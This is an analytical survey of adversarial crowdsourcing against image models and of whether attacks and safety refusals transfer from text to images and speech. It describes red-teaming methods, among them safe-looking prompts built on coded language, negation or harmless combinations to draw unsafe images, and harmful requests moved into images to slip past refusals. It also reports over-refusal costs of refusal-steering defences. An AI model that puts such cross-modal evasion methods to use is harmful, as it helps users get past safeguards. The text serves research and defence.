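A writer whose sentence fails to fool a text classifier can change a word and try again within seconds. Few people can produce a realistic photograph on demand, so campaigns against image models have to give the crowd a different task, such as finding existing photographs that a classifier mislabels, asking questions about a photograph, or writing prompts for an image generator.

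### Choosing photographs

Google researchers launched CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) in 2020 and kept it open until 30 April 2021. It had much the same aim as *Beat the Machine*. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) asked for unaltered pictures that people could label reliably but classifiers would confidently mislabel.

The pictures came from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million photographs. A machine had labelled them, and people had checked only a small portion of the labels. The organisers selected 1.3 million pictures and about two dozen labels, including "bird", "muffin", "athlete" and "funeral". According to their slides, *CATS4ML* (Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues, 2021), participants searched the collection's website for a label such as "muffin", looked for results that contained no muffin,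 and uploaded a list of the pictures they had found. A picture-label pair scored if human raters disagreed with the machine. A picture of a bagel could score twice if the machine had labelled it "doughnut" and had also failed to label it "bagel".

Participants learned their scores only when the leaderboard was next updated. They could see the labels a machine had already given a picture, but they could not query a model themselves or alter a picture that nearly fooled it.

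According to *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), only ten people submitted entries. They sent in more than 14,000 pairs, and 10,668 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and invalid entries. About a quarter were for "bird".

Nineteen paid raters in the United States, India and Canada then judged whether the label applied to each picture. For 8,326 pairs on which people's answers differed from each other or from a model's, another 14 raters saw a model's answer and judged whether it was correct. The researchers counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of all these raters gave the same answer. By this standard, 40% of the pictures clearly showed what the label named, 21% clearly did not, and 38% were ambiguous.

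The researchers ran six classifiers on the 6,564 clear pairs. At least one classifier was wrong on 4,780 of them, and all six were wrong on 710. The six were versions of one design, built between 2015 and 2022, so a picture that fooled them all might not fool a different kind of classifier. All six agreed with the raters on the remaining 1,784 pairs. Some of these were probably participants' mistakes, which an immediate answer from a model could have exposed before they submitted the picture.

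The kind of error depended on the label. About 80% of the pictures submitted for "muffin" and "chopsticks" clearly lacked the object, so the only error a classifier could make on them was a false positive. Most of the pictures for "athlete", "child" and "smile" clearly matched the label, so the only possible error was a false negative.

The second group of raters also chose reasons for the errors. Among the 710 pictures that fooled every classifier, the most common reason was that the picture showed something similar to the labelled object, such as a bat instead of a bird. At least a quarter of the raters chose this reason for 55% of these pictures, an unusual depiction of the object for 33%, and a misleading background for 30%. Across all 4,671 pictures in this analysis that fooled at least one classifier, unusual depictions came first with 1,768, followed by backgrounds with 1,294 and visual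 similarity with 1,083. These counts do not support Parrish and colleagues' statement that visual similarity is the most frequent reason for errors in general.

### When people disagree about a bird

The organisers had expected some labels to be difficult. A photograph rarely shows whether a person in a white coat is a physician or whether a festive dinner is for Thanksgiving, and 78 of the 94 "Thanksgiving" pairs were ambiguous. More than half of the 2,781 pairs for "bird" were also ambiguous, although that label seems much simpler. Raters disagreed about paintings of birds, team mascots and whole roast chickens. For one drawing, most American raters accepted the label, most Canadian raters rejected it, and every Indian rater was unsure.

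These disagreements are about what the category includes. A roast chicken is a bird for some purposes and not for others, and the task didn't specify a purpose. Participants probably found such pictures more often by looking for disagreement with a machine than they would have by browsing at random, but the researchers did not have people rate a random sample for comparison.

The wording of the question may have mattered too. When the second group judged the model's verdict instead of the label, the overall result changed for 36% of the pairs. Nearly all the changes were between a clear verdict and an ambiguous one, and only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. These changes can't all be attributed to the wording, because the second group also consisted of different people, included no Canadians and saw mostly contested pictures. Still, a campaign that asks its validators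 "Was the model right?" may end up with a different set of errors from one that asks them for the label.

### Asking questions about photographs

In visual question answering campaigns, people write questions as they do in text campaigns, but about a picture instead of a passage. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, used Dynabench to collect a dataset called AdVQA. They believed they were the first to use this adversarial method on a task that combines two modalities. The target model had won a 2020 competition on VQA v2, the standard dataset, on which the best models were approaching human accuracy.

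The procedure was close to ANLI's, including the bonus for confirmed errors. A Mechanical Turk worker asked questions about a photograph until the model answered one wrongly. The worker could skip the photograph after three failed attempts or stop after ten.

Validators, again two with a third to settle disagreements, judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of the USA?" would be invalid because it can be answered without a picture. Ten more people then answered each remaining question or marked it unanswerable. These answers matter because workers in this task never supply a correct answer, whereas ANLI writers start from a target label.

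The published total is 75,669 questions. Workers claimed that 33,074 of these (43.7%) had fooled the model, and validators confirmed 28,522 (37.7% of the total). Only 14% of the claimed errors failed validation, compared with 38–51% in ANLI. It is probably easier to see that a model has miscounted the people in a room than to decide whether a passage supports a statement.

Sheng and colleagues compare the 37.7% rate with ANLI's overall rate of 9.5% and conclude that models are much easier to fool at visual question answering. Their other figures cast doubt on that conclusion. Workers needed an average of 5.25 tries per confirmed error, so 28,522 errors should have taken about 150,000 questions, twice the published total. That total may leave out most of the failed tries, which ANLI's rates include. Comparing average tries and times is fairer.

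| | Mean tries per confirmed error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| AdVQA | 5.25 | 226 seconds |
| ANLI, round 2 | 6.4 | 355 seconds |

By these measures, AdVQA's target model was harder to fool than ANLI's first model and easier to fool than its second. The rules on when workers could stop also differed, so this ranking is only approximate.

### What the questions exposed

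In AdVQA's test set, 42% of the questions have a numerical answer, compared with 12% in VQA v2, and 18% are yes-or-no questions, compared with 38%. Many questions also require reading text in the image, such as one that asks for the brand of a television, which the model could get from the logo. In the smaller validation set, the words that a text-recognition program could find in the image included the answer to about 15% of the questions.

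The table shows accuracy on ordinary questions and on AdVQA's test set. People's accuracy is their agreement with each other's answers.

| Who or what answered | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| Target model | 73.6% | 10.3% |
| The same design, trained again | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| VisualBERT | 70.4% | 28.7% |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.7% | 33.5% |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.5% | 26.9% |
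| The commonest answer to each type of question | – | 27.4% |

The target model scores above zero because the metric gives partial credit for an answer that a few of the ten people also gave. On a sample of questions where all ten agreed, the model's accuracy was about 0.1%.

People did better on AdVQA than on VQA v2, so the AdVQA questions were not simply obscure or badly written. People probably did better partly because validators had removed unclear questions.

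Retraining the target model's design from a different random starting point raised accuracy by 16 points, so some of AdVQA's questions exploit quirks of one trained model. The new copy also had an advantage, because the researchers used AdVQA's validation set to choose the best version of each comparison model. But it did about as well as the other designs, so the questions seem unfairly hard only for the target model itself, whereas ANLI's were unfairly hard for the whole RoBERTa family.

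The way the questions were selected still affects the scores of models other than the target. On yes-or-no questions, VisualBERT was right only 56% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 62% of the time. A question whose correct answer was "no" could enter the dataset only if the target model answered it incorrectly, and a model with similar biases will often make the same mistake. A score below that of a constant guess therefore shows that the models share biases, not that they are worse than guessing at interpreting images in general.

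VILLA, a version of the model UNITER, was trained to withstand small calculated disturbances. This training did not help against the questions people wrote for AdVQA, on which the larger version of VILLA scored 25.8% and the larger UNITER 26.9%.

There is little evidence on the effect of training models on the crowd's questions. After further training on AdVQA's validation set (about 5,100 questions), VisualBERT's accuracy on the test set rose from 28.7% to 33.1%, and a similar model gained 5.5 points. The researchers did not compare this with training on the same amount of additional ordinary data, and they did not report whether accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

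All these models date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. *WorldBench* still uses this design with four target models, which should make the result depend less on the quirks of any single model.

### Writing prompts for image generators

An image generator takes text as input, so people can attack it by writing, as they would attack a text classifier. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) describe a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. They were less interested in openly harmful prompts because prompt filters can catch many of them.

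Participants typed a prompt on Dynabench and saw up to 12 pictures from five generators (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion). The screen did not show which generator made each one. Participants could revise the prompt as often as they liked. When they found an unsafe picture, they selected it, named the harm and the kind of attack, and described in plain words what it showed.

The first round ran from July to October 2023. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One participant tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied 37% of all submissions. Even if the other 87 had contributed equally, the round would have been only as varied as one with about 32 equally productive people, according to the formula used earlier for categories of attack.

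Instead of pay, the organisers offered leaderboard places and a chance to publish at a workshop, and they recruited partly through university hackathons. Website statistics suggest that 58% of participants were in North America, 21% in Asia and 13% in Europe, with almost none in Africa. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* acknowledges the lack of geographic diversity, and the organisers planned to recruit in sub-Saharan Africa for the second round.

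Unlike most text campaigns, the competition directly rewarded variety. Participants scored higher if their prompts used several kinds of attack, led to several kinds of harm, differed in meaning and included few near-duplicates.

For half of the submissions, participants reported no deliberate attack and could not say why the generator had failed. Other prompts named something that looks like a prohibited subject, used coded language, or combined two things that are harmless separately. From participants' comments, the researchers also found that generators often ignored negation and drew what the prompt said to leave out. Images generated from vague prompts reflected default assumptions about who does what, and some phrases had a second meaning that only people from a particular culture would notice.

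### Judging harm

In this competition, an attack succeeds only if the picture is unsafe and the prompt is safe. The organisers thought it unethical to make participants check each other's disturbing pictures, so they hired 14 professional safety raters. Five of them judged each prompt and its picture, and the participant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe.

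Raters agreed with participants much more often about some harms than others. The table shows the number of pictures in which participants or raters saw each kind of harm.

| Harm | Participants | At least one rater of five | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols or harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
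| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

Quaye and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in the third row to differences in people's backgrounds, but the procedure could also explain it. Participants saw up to 12 pictures for a prompt and could notice if they all showed the same kind of person, whereas raters saw only the one picture the participant had selected. A dozen pictures that all show poor people from a certain country would suggest a stereotype, even though any one of them may be unobjectionable. If this was the cause, showing raters the whole set would have helped more than recruiting more diverse raters.

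Raters also disputed whether the prompts were harmless. Most raters considered the picture unsafe in about 70% of the pairs, counting "unsure" as unsafe, but most considered the prompt safe in only 52%. About 31% of the pairs, or roughly 470 (a figure calculated here from the published breakdown), met both conditions. The raters judged the picture first and could still see it when they judged the prompt, so an unpleasant picture may have made an innocent prompt look suspicious. Showing prompts and pictures to separate groups of raters would avoid this.

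Automated filters were a poor substitute for the raters. The researchers' text filters missed 69% of the prompts that raters considered unsafe. Their image filters missed only 14% of the unsafe images, but Stable Diffusion's public filter, which mainly screens for sexual content, missed 60%.

### Human prompts and machine variations

The competition collected 6,105 prompts over four rounds, or 3,748 without duplicates. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could generate more from them. The researchers chose 1,000 human prompts, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. Four language models then rewrote every prompt using seven strategies the researchers had found in the human prompts, such as vagueness, negation or a change of place. A program kept the four most dissimilar variations for each strategy, which produced 27,650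 new prompts after some refusals.

For comparison, language models wrote about 1,000 prompts from the human examples alone and another 1,050 from the strategies alone. Three automated filters checked the resulting pictures: NudeNet for nudity, the Stable Diffusion filter mainly for sexual content, and Q16 for inappropriate content in general.

| Prompts | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter | Flagged by Q16 | Different places named |
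|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Machine, from human examples only | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Machine, from strategies only | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Machine, from both | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

The researchers describe the combined method as comparable in success to the human prompts. Its success rate was lower than theirs according to two filters and higher according to the third. The comparison is uneven because the human results come from pictures that participants selected for looking unsafe, while the machine results include every picture the generators produced. Rerunning the human prompts and counting every picture would probably lower their rates.

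The filters are also poorly suited to three of the four harms. In the combined set, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 41% of the pictures from the "bias" group and 40% of those from the "sexual" group. Either many variations had drifted from their original subject or the filter raised many false alarms. Nobody looked at the pictures to find out which, or checked whether the new prompts still looked harmless, which was half of the original definition of success.

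The machine-written prompts named more places than the human ones, but the study did not look for new attack strategies among them. The combined set was 28 times as large as the human set, which gave it far more chances to name new places, but the set written from human examples alone was about the same size as the human set and still named three times as many. A prompt that names a new place can still use a known strategy, and changing the place was itself one of the seven strategies, all of which came from people. The study shows that machines can spread known attacks across many settings in about 12 hours of computing, while the human prompts took months to collect.

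### How much of the method carries over

None of these papers reports the monetary cost per confirmed error, but the number of human judgements is a rough substitute. The figures in the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | ANLI | CATS4ML | AdVQA | Adversarial Nibbler, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | A statement about a passage | An existing picture for a label | A question about a picture | A prompt and one resulting picture |
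| When they see the result | At once | When the leaderboard changes | At once | At once |
| What counts as an error | A wrong label | A label that at least 66% of raters contradict | A wrong answer to a valid question | An unsafe picture from a safe prompt |
| Claimed errors confirmed | 49–62% | 45% | 86% | 31% |
| Judgements per confirmed error | 3–6 | 67 | 12–14 | 16 |

The 67 judgements for CATS4ML partly reflect the researchers' interest in disagreement, and the first release of the data relied on only five per pair. Most of AdVQA's judgements were the ten answers to each question. Its validators alone made two to four judgements per confirmed error, no more than ANLI's. The time per judgement also varies widely. Nibbler's raters spent about five minutes on each pair, or about 80 minutes for each confirmed success.

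Asking questions about pictures is the closest equivalent of text collection, because writers get an immediate answer and can try again, and validators can usually agree on whether the model was wrong. Prompting an image generator also gives fast feedback, but there is no single correct answer, so the result depends heavily on how the organisers define harm and what they show the raters. People searching for photographs in CATS4ML got no immediate feedback, though search campaigns can provide it, as *Beat the Machine* did.

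None of the three campaigns used dynamic collection. CATS4ML and AdVQA each collected data once, although Sheng and colleagues suggested putting newer models in the loop later. Nibbler collected prompts against public generators in four rounds, but the organisers did not retrain the generators on those prompts. The campaigns showed that a crowd can find errors in image models, but did not test whether repeated rounds of attack and retraining would make the models harder to fool.

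## Paired tests: whether attacks and defences carry over from text to images and speech

A paired test can show whether a sentence that fools a model in writing would also fool it in another form. Researchers give a model the same content twice, once as text and once as an image or a recording, and compare the two answers for each item. AdVQA, Adversarial Nibbler and the other image campaigns don't allow this comparison because they collected new attacks on image models.

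### Why a high failure rate does not prove transfer

The obvious measure is the share of successful text attacks that also succeed in the second modality. On its own it is misleading, because a model may simply be bad at the second modality. The test therefore also needs items that the model got right as text. For speech, attack transfer is the difference between two failure rates:

P(fails as speech | failed as text) − P(fails as speech | correct as text)

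Suppose two systems label the same 200 written NLI items and each gets 100 right. Researchers then read all 200 items aloud to both systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Speech failures among the 100 items that failed as text | 80 | 60 |
| Speech failures among the 100 items that were correct as text | 80 | 10 |
| Speech failure rate for all 200 items | 80% | 35% |
| Attack transfer | 0 points | 50 points |

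When the items are spoken, System A fails on 80% of the successful text attacks, but it also fails on 80% of the items it handled correctly as text. Trouble with the reader's accent could produce this result. With System B, fewer text attacks carry over to speech, but the items it got wrong as text are six times as likely to fail in speech as the items it got right, so the text and speech failures probably have a common cause.

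Wrong labels can make a positive difference misleading. A model that correctly answers a mislabelled item in both forms will be marked wrong twice, which looks like transfer. Careful validation is therefore as important here as in the original campaign.

Chance makes attacks appear to transfer less often than they do. Many models answer the same question differently when asked again, so some items that failed once as text would pass on a second try. Researchers can measure this by repeating the text test. If only 75% of the text failures recur, a 60% failure rate for those items in speech should be compared with 75% rather than 100%.

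Conversion can also change the correct answer. In the ANLI item about Greg's survey, a speaker who stresses "some" makes it clearer that Greg did not give all the information. People therefore need to judge the converted item again.

### How images and sound enter a language model

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes a typical multimodal model as having three parts. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the result together with the written prompt to produce the answer. Models that accept speech directly generally do the same with an audio encoder.

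The language model draws the conclusions in every modality, so it may make the same errors of meaning in each. A model that misunderstands "laid waste to" in ANLI's García item will probably do so whether it receives the words as text, a recording or a photograph of a page.

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests mainly with written examples. D'Incà and colleagues explain that unsafe images and videos are harder to collect, so most multimodal models inherit their refusals from their language model and receive little further safety training. These refusals depend on the internal patterns that harmful words produce. A picture of what those words describe may produce a pattern similar enough for the model to describe the picture but too different to trigger a refusal.

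### Toxic captions and toxic pictures

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a large gap of this kind in three models that are now old. They took 20,531 pictures from two public collections of harmful images and had another model write a caption for each. They gave the three models either the picture or the caption, with an instruction to describe the harmful content. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

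In the pornography category, Qwen-VL-Chat resisted 70.64% of the texts but only 4.23% of the images with the same meaning. Its underlying language model, tested separately, resisted 72.96% of the texts. Adding vision therefore hardly weakened the model's refusals of text, but those refusals rarely extended to images. The other two models, LLaVA-1.6 and InstructBLIP, resisted 27% and 15% of the texts in this category and about 1% of the images.

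These totals also limit how much attack transfer was possible. Of every 1,000 pairs given to Qwen-VL-Chat, about 294 failed as text and 958 failed as images, so only 42 pictures did not fool the model. If all 42 belonged to pairs the model had resisted as text, the image failure rate would be 94% for those pairs and 100% for the text failures, a transfer of 6 points. If all 42 belonged to the text failures, transfer would be −14 points. Knowing whether a caption fooled the model therefore barely helps predict whether the picture would. The pictures succeeded because refusals were missing rather than because successful text attacks carried over.

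Xu and colleagues traced refusals to particular layers (successive processing stages) of a language model by looking for the layer where words such as "sorry" first became the most probable. Hiding the harmful words in those layers disrupted refusals more than hiding them in other layers. In the same layers, a picture's internal representation was not similar enough to that of its caption.

They then developed a training method that uses related texts to bring the two representations closer. They report that it extended refusals to images without any safety training on images, and that the model stayed about as good at other visual tasks. This is an early example of defence transfer, although it required training a new vision-language model.

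The pairs are not perfectly matched. A caption may describe the harmful part of a picture more explicitly than the picture shows it, or leave it out. The categories also include alcohol and cigarettes, and it isn't clear that a model makes a mistake by describing a photograph of a cigarette.

### Reading a passage correctly but using it differently

A model can fail on an image of text because it misreads the words, or because it reads them correctly but uses them differently than it would in ordinary text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) separated these causes in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* by giving 13 models the same passage either as ordinary text or as an image of black text on white.

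To find each model's answer from memory, they asked it each question five times without a passage and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then added a passage that supported a different answer and asked three more times. They counted a model as following the passage only if all three replies gave the passage's answer. Following the passage isn't always a mistake, because the model's memory may be wrong. The relevant result is whether the answer changes with the form of the passage.

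The questions came from two datasets. A language model wrote the passages in ConflictQA, while NQ-Swap uses existing passages in which another name replaces the correct answer. The table shows how often six of the models followed the passage, calculated here from the published differences.

| Model | ConflictQA, as text | ConflictQA, as image | NQ-Swap, as text | NQ-Swap, as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
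| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL3-8B | 94% | 92% | 65% | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 92% | 77% | 57% | 28% |

On each dataset, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text, though sometimes by only a point or two. The two LLaVA models did the opposite.

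Lee and colleagues also asked the last three models in the table to copy out the text in the images. The copies scored between 98 and 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which 100 means all the words match in order. LLaVA scored 99.15 on NQ-Swap but followed the passage only half as often when it came as an image as when it came as text.

A score of 99 allows about one wrong word in 100, and the conflict in NQ-Swap depends on a single name. But misreading could explain LLaVA's result only if it affected that name about half the time, which is unlikely with so few errors overall. The researchers did not report transcriptions for the commercial models, but misreading would probably make a model follow the image less often, so it can't easily explain why Claude followed images more.

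The way a system prepares an image seems to affect whether it follows text or images. The researchers changed only how Qwen2.5-VL-7B resizes and divides images, making it work more like LLaVA. On a preference scale from −100 (follows only text) to 100 (follows only images), Qwen's score on NQ-Swap moved from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. The change may also have made the words harder to read, and there is no transcription score for this setting.

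Preferences were even less stable when a model received two conflicting passages, one as text and one as an image. On ConflictQA, InternVL3-8B strongly favoured whichever came last, with a preference of 59 when the image was last and −93 when the text was. Reversing the order changed the preferred modality for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. These counts are approximate because two of the published tables give opposite directions for one model's preference. A paired test that combines text and images should therefore use both orders.

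Simple remedies did little to make the models consistent. Telling GPT-5.4 to consider both the text and the image raised its preference for the image from 2 to 71 when the image came first. Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples worked better. The model followed misleading images less often (83%, down from 93%) and reliable images more often (84%, up from 80%). But when two passages conflicted, it still strongly preferred the later one.

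### Harmful requests in other forms

The same study tested harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark with 13 types of request. The researchers moved the whole request from the text into an image and measured how often the model complied. The averages below are calculated from the results for each type.

| Model | Request as text | Request as image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50% | 59% |
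| InternVL3-38B | 37% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58% | 72% |

The averages depend heavily on what the benchmark counts as harmful. Qwen answered 99% of the written requests for financial advice, though answering them is not clearly a failure. For illegal activity, Qwen's compliance rose only from 0% to 1%, while LLaVA's rose from 4% to 10% and InternVL's stayed at 0%.

These figures show that changing the form of a request can weaken refusals, but they can't show whether attacks transfer. If we treat Qwen's averages as rates for a single pool of requests, the share of successful text attacks that also worked as images could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. Only the results for individual requests could narrow that range.

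Research from 2026 has also found that text attacks often carry over to speech.

### Training with one modality left out

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides most of the numbers needed to measure defence transfer. OmniGuard is a guardrail, a separate model that checks whether material is safe for another AI system to handle. It accepts text, images, video and audio, names the rule that unsafe material breaks and explains its verdict.

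The researchers built OmniGuard by training Qwen2.5-Omni, which already accepted all four modalities, on labelled examples with explanations written by larger models. They repeated the training four times, leaving out a different modality each time. The table compares F1 scores. The first and last columns are for the larger version of OmniGuard, and the paper doesn't specify the model size for the middle two.

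| Test modality | Before safety training | Trained without this modality | Trained with it but without another | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 75.2 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 65.8 |

(For text, the paper prints 84.7 and 88.1 as the two middle F1 scores and gives 77.4 and 80.1 as accuracy. The table assumes that it swapped them, because the fully trained model has an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0 on text.)

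Training without examples from a modality still raised the score in that modality by 10 to 21 points. Including those examples added at most 3 points, and nothing for audio. Differences this small may be noise, since the model trained on all modalities scored lower on images than the one trained without images. Zhu and colleagues report average scores of 81.8 with the tested modality in the training data and 79.4 without it, but these leave out audio. Including audio lowers the averages to 77.5 and 75.8.

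The results don't show that training on text alone would be enough, because the model trained without images still learned from about 60,000 videos, which also consist of images. Nobody trained a version only on text and tested it on images, although that would be the most direct test.

The speech results give some evidence about the role of text. The audio score in the third column is the average for three models, one trained without text, one without images and one without video. Zhu and colleagues report that the model trained without text did worse on spoken prompts, which lowered the average, but they do not give its score. If the other two models scored 65.8, like the fully trained one, the model without text would have scored about 62.

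The researchers think that the model had learned from the written prompts to recognise the same content in speech. That is plausible, because they made the spoken prompts by synthesising speech from texts in WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and the written training data included many more texts from the same collection. But text made up about 60% of the listed training examples, so removing it also left the model with much less data. A fair comparison would remove an equal number of examples from another modality.

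Results for synthetic speech may not apply to other recordings. The fully trained model had an F1 of 87.8 on the synthesised prompts but 43.7 on MuTox, an existing audio dataset. Some of this gap could come from a lower share of toxic items in MuTox, because F1 tends to fall when such items are rare.

The written and spoken versions of WildGuardMix don't form a proper paired test either. The model's accuracy and F1 imply that at most 22% of the written items were unsafe, compared with at least 39% of the spoken ones, so the two tests must have used different items or labels.

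### Using refusal signals found in text

D'Incà and colleagues tried to extend a model's existing refusals to images and video without training it. They gave the model harmful written requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered, and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the model at a given layer. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

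d = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

The result, d, is called a refusal direction. The model is more likely to refuse an input whose activations point in this direction. The researchers measured how far each picture's activations pointed this way, then pushed them further in that direction.

In most layers, this increased refusals more for unsafe pictures than for safe ones, so the signal from text applied to images. But it also caused many false refusals. In one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe pictures. The picture format alone had already moved the activations towards refusal, whether or not the picture was safe.

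To correct for this, the researchers showed the model randomly coloured images and subtracted their average activations from those of each real picture. The activations for unsafe pictures then moved towards refusal, and those for safe pictures moved towards acceptance. The finished method, MARS, changes the activations only if they still point towards refusal after this correction. It also limits the size of the change and uses written examples to choose the layer.

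The table shows refusal rates before and after MARS. The last column gives accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Unsafe video requests refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | not tested | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
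| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

The method produced large gains on images for every model without using any unsafe images. The correction with coloured images is essential, since without it Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures. Video results were good for three models but poor for InternVL 3.5, which still refused fewer than one in eight unsafe requests. Qwen3.5 lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro, nearly a third of its correct answers, and 13 points on a related test. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as "modest over-refusal", which understates the loss on MMMU-Pro.

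Even a false-refusal rate of 10% can be a serious problem if most pictures are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures are unsafe. InternVL 3.5 would refuse about 70 of these instead of 11, but also about 1,020 safe pictures instead of 50.

Refusal rates can also overstate safety. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry". On HADES, a benchmark of attacks that combine harmful images and instructions, InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3% of requests by this measure after MARS. But a separate safety model classified only 79.8% of its replies as safe, so at least 8% of the replies contained a refusal phrase but were still classified as unsafe.

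### Harm that depends on the picture

Some requests are harmful only when the text and picture are combined, so a filter that checks only the text cannot detect the harm. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "I want to fly" with a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests with explicitly harmful text, but to 53.3% when the picture carried the harmful meaning. The researchers then examined 200 unsafe replies to requests with harmless wording. In 37% of them, the model seemed to ignore the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but did not recognise the danger. In one case, it identified a gun and then gave advice on changing its parts. As in the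 tests with printed passages, the model had perceived what the image contained in most of these failures.

The researchers also used a signal from written requests to strengthen refusals, but their method, SRT, is not a pure transfer from text. They calculated the difference between the model's activations for harmful texts it refused and for harmful text-picture pairs it answered. They then adjusted this signal with 300 harmful examples from the VLSBench benchmark and 217 harmless ones from another benchmark, leaving the model itself unchanged.

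The table shows the share of unsafe replies before and after SRT for two of the four main models.

| Test | Where the harmful meaning comes from | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | Picture | 34% → 1% | 89% → 12% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Picture | 43% → 23% | 78% → 35% |
| HoliSafe, harmless text and unsafe picture | Picture | 92% → 64% | 100% → 91% |
| SIUO | Combination of harmless text and harmless picture | 47% → 20% | 70% → 31% |
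| HoliSafe, unsafe text and harmless picture | Text | 33% → 8% | 80% → 12% |

The VLSBench result is the least informative, because SRT's training data included examples from that benchmark. The gains on SIUO are better evidence, and they did not come only from more refusals, since the share of Qwen's replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%. But on HoliSafe's unsafe pictures, Qwen with SRT still gave an unsafe reply in almost two thirds of cases, and LLaVA-OneVision with SRT did so in nine out of ten.

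Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that already refuses harmful text reliably. D'Incà and colleagues mention the same limitation for MARS. Both methods extend an ability the model already has, so neither would teach it to understand a new idiom or a difficult inference.

### A paired test with crowd-written examples

None of these five studies converted a crowd-written set such as ANLI into speech or images, or tested whether training on such a set reduced errors in those modalities. Machines generated much of their material, including Xu's captions, the ConflictQA passages and OmniGuard's synthetic voices. The defence studies measured refusals or harmful replies, except for OmniGuard, which assigns safety labels. An NLI item usually contains nothing to refuse, so a stronger refusal signal would not help a model label it correctly.

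A direct test could begin by asking people to write new NLI items to fool a current multimodal model in text. ANLI has been public for years, so a current model may have learned its answers. The researchers would keep the confirmed model errors. As a comparison group for measuring attack transfer, they would also keep valid items that the same people wrote on the same passages and that the model labelled correctly.

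Several people would then record themselves reading every item aloud, and the researchers would also make an image of each item's text. Printed text is the only exact visual version of most items, because a photograph of the scene would add some details and leave out others. New validators would judge the recordings without seeing the text. The model would label each version several times and, in a separate task, transcribe it. The researchers could then calculate transfer for all items and again for only those the model had transcribed correctly. A large difference between the two results would suggest that misreading or mishearing had substantially affected transfer.

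Such a test would need only about 500 items in each group to estimate transfer with a margin of error of about 5 points, if the speech failure rates were about 60% and 10%. This assumes that the items are independent, so a campaign in which the same few writers produced many of the items would need more.

To measure how well a defence carries over from text, the researchers would train one copy of the model on adversarial text and another on the same amount of standard text, and leave a third unchanged. All three would then label new items presented as text, speech and images. The test should include ordinary items as well as adversarial ones, as in the controlled experiments on text.

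A fourth system could transcribe each recording and pass the transcript to the copy trained on adversarial text. If this system made fewer errors than the same copy given the recordings directly, the training would have taught the model something useful that did not fully carry over to speech.
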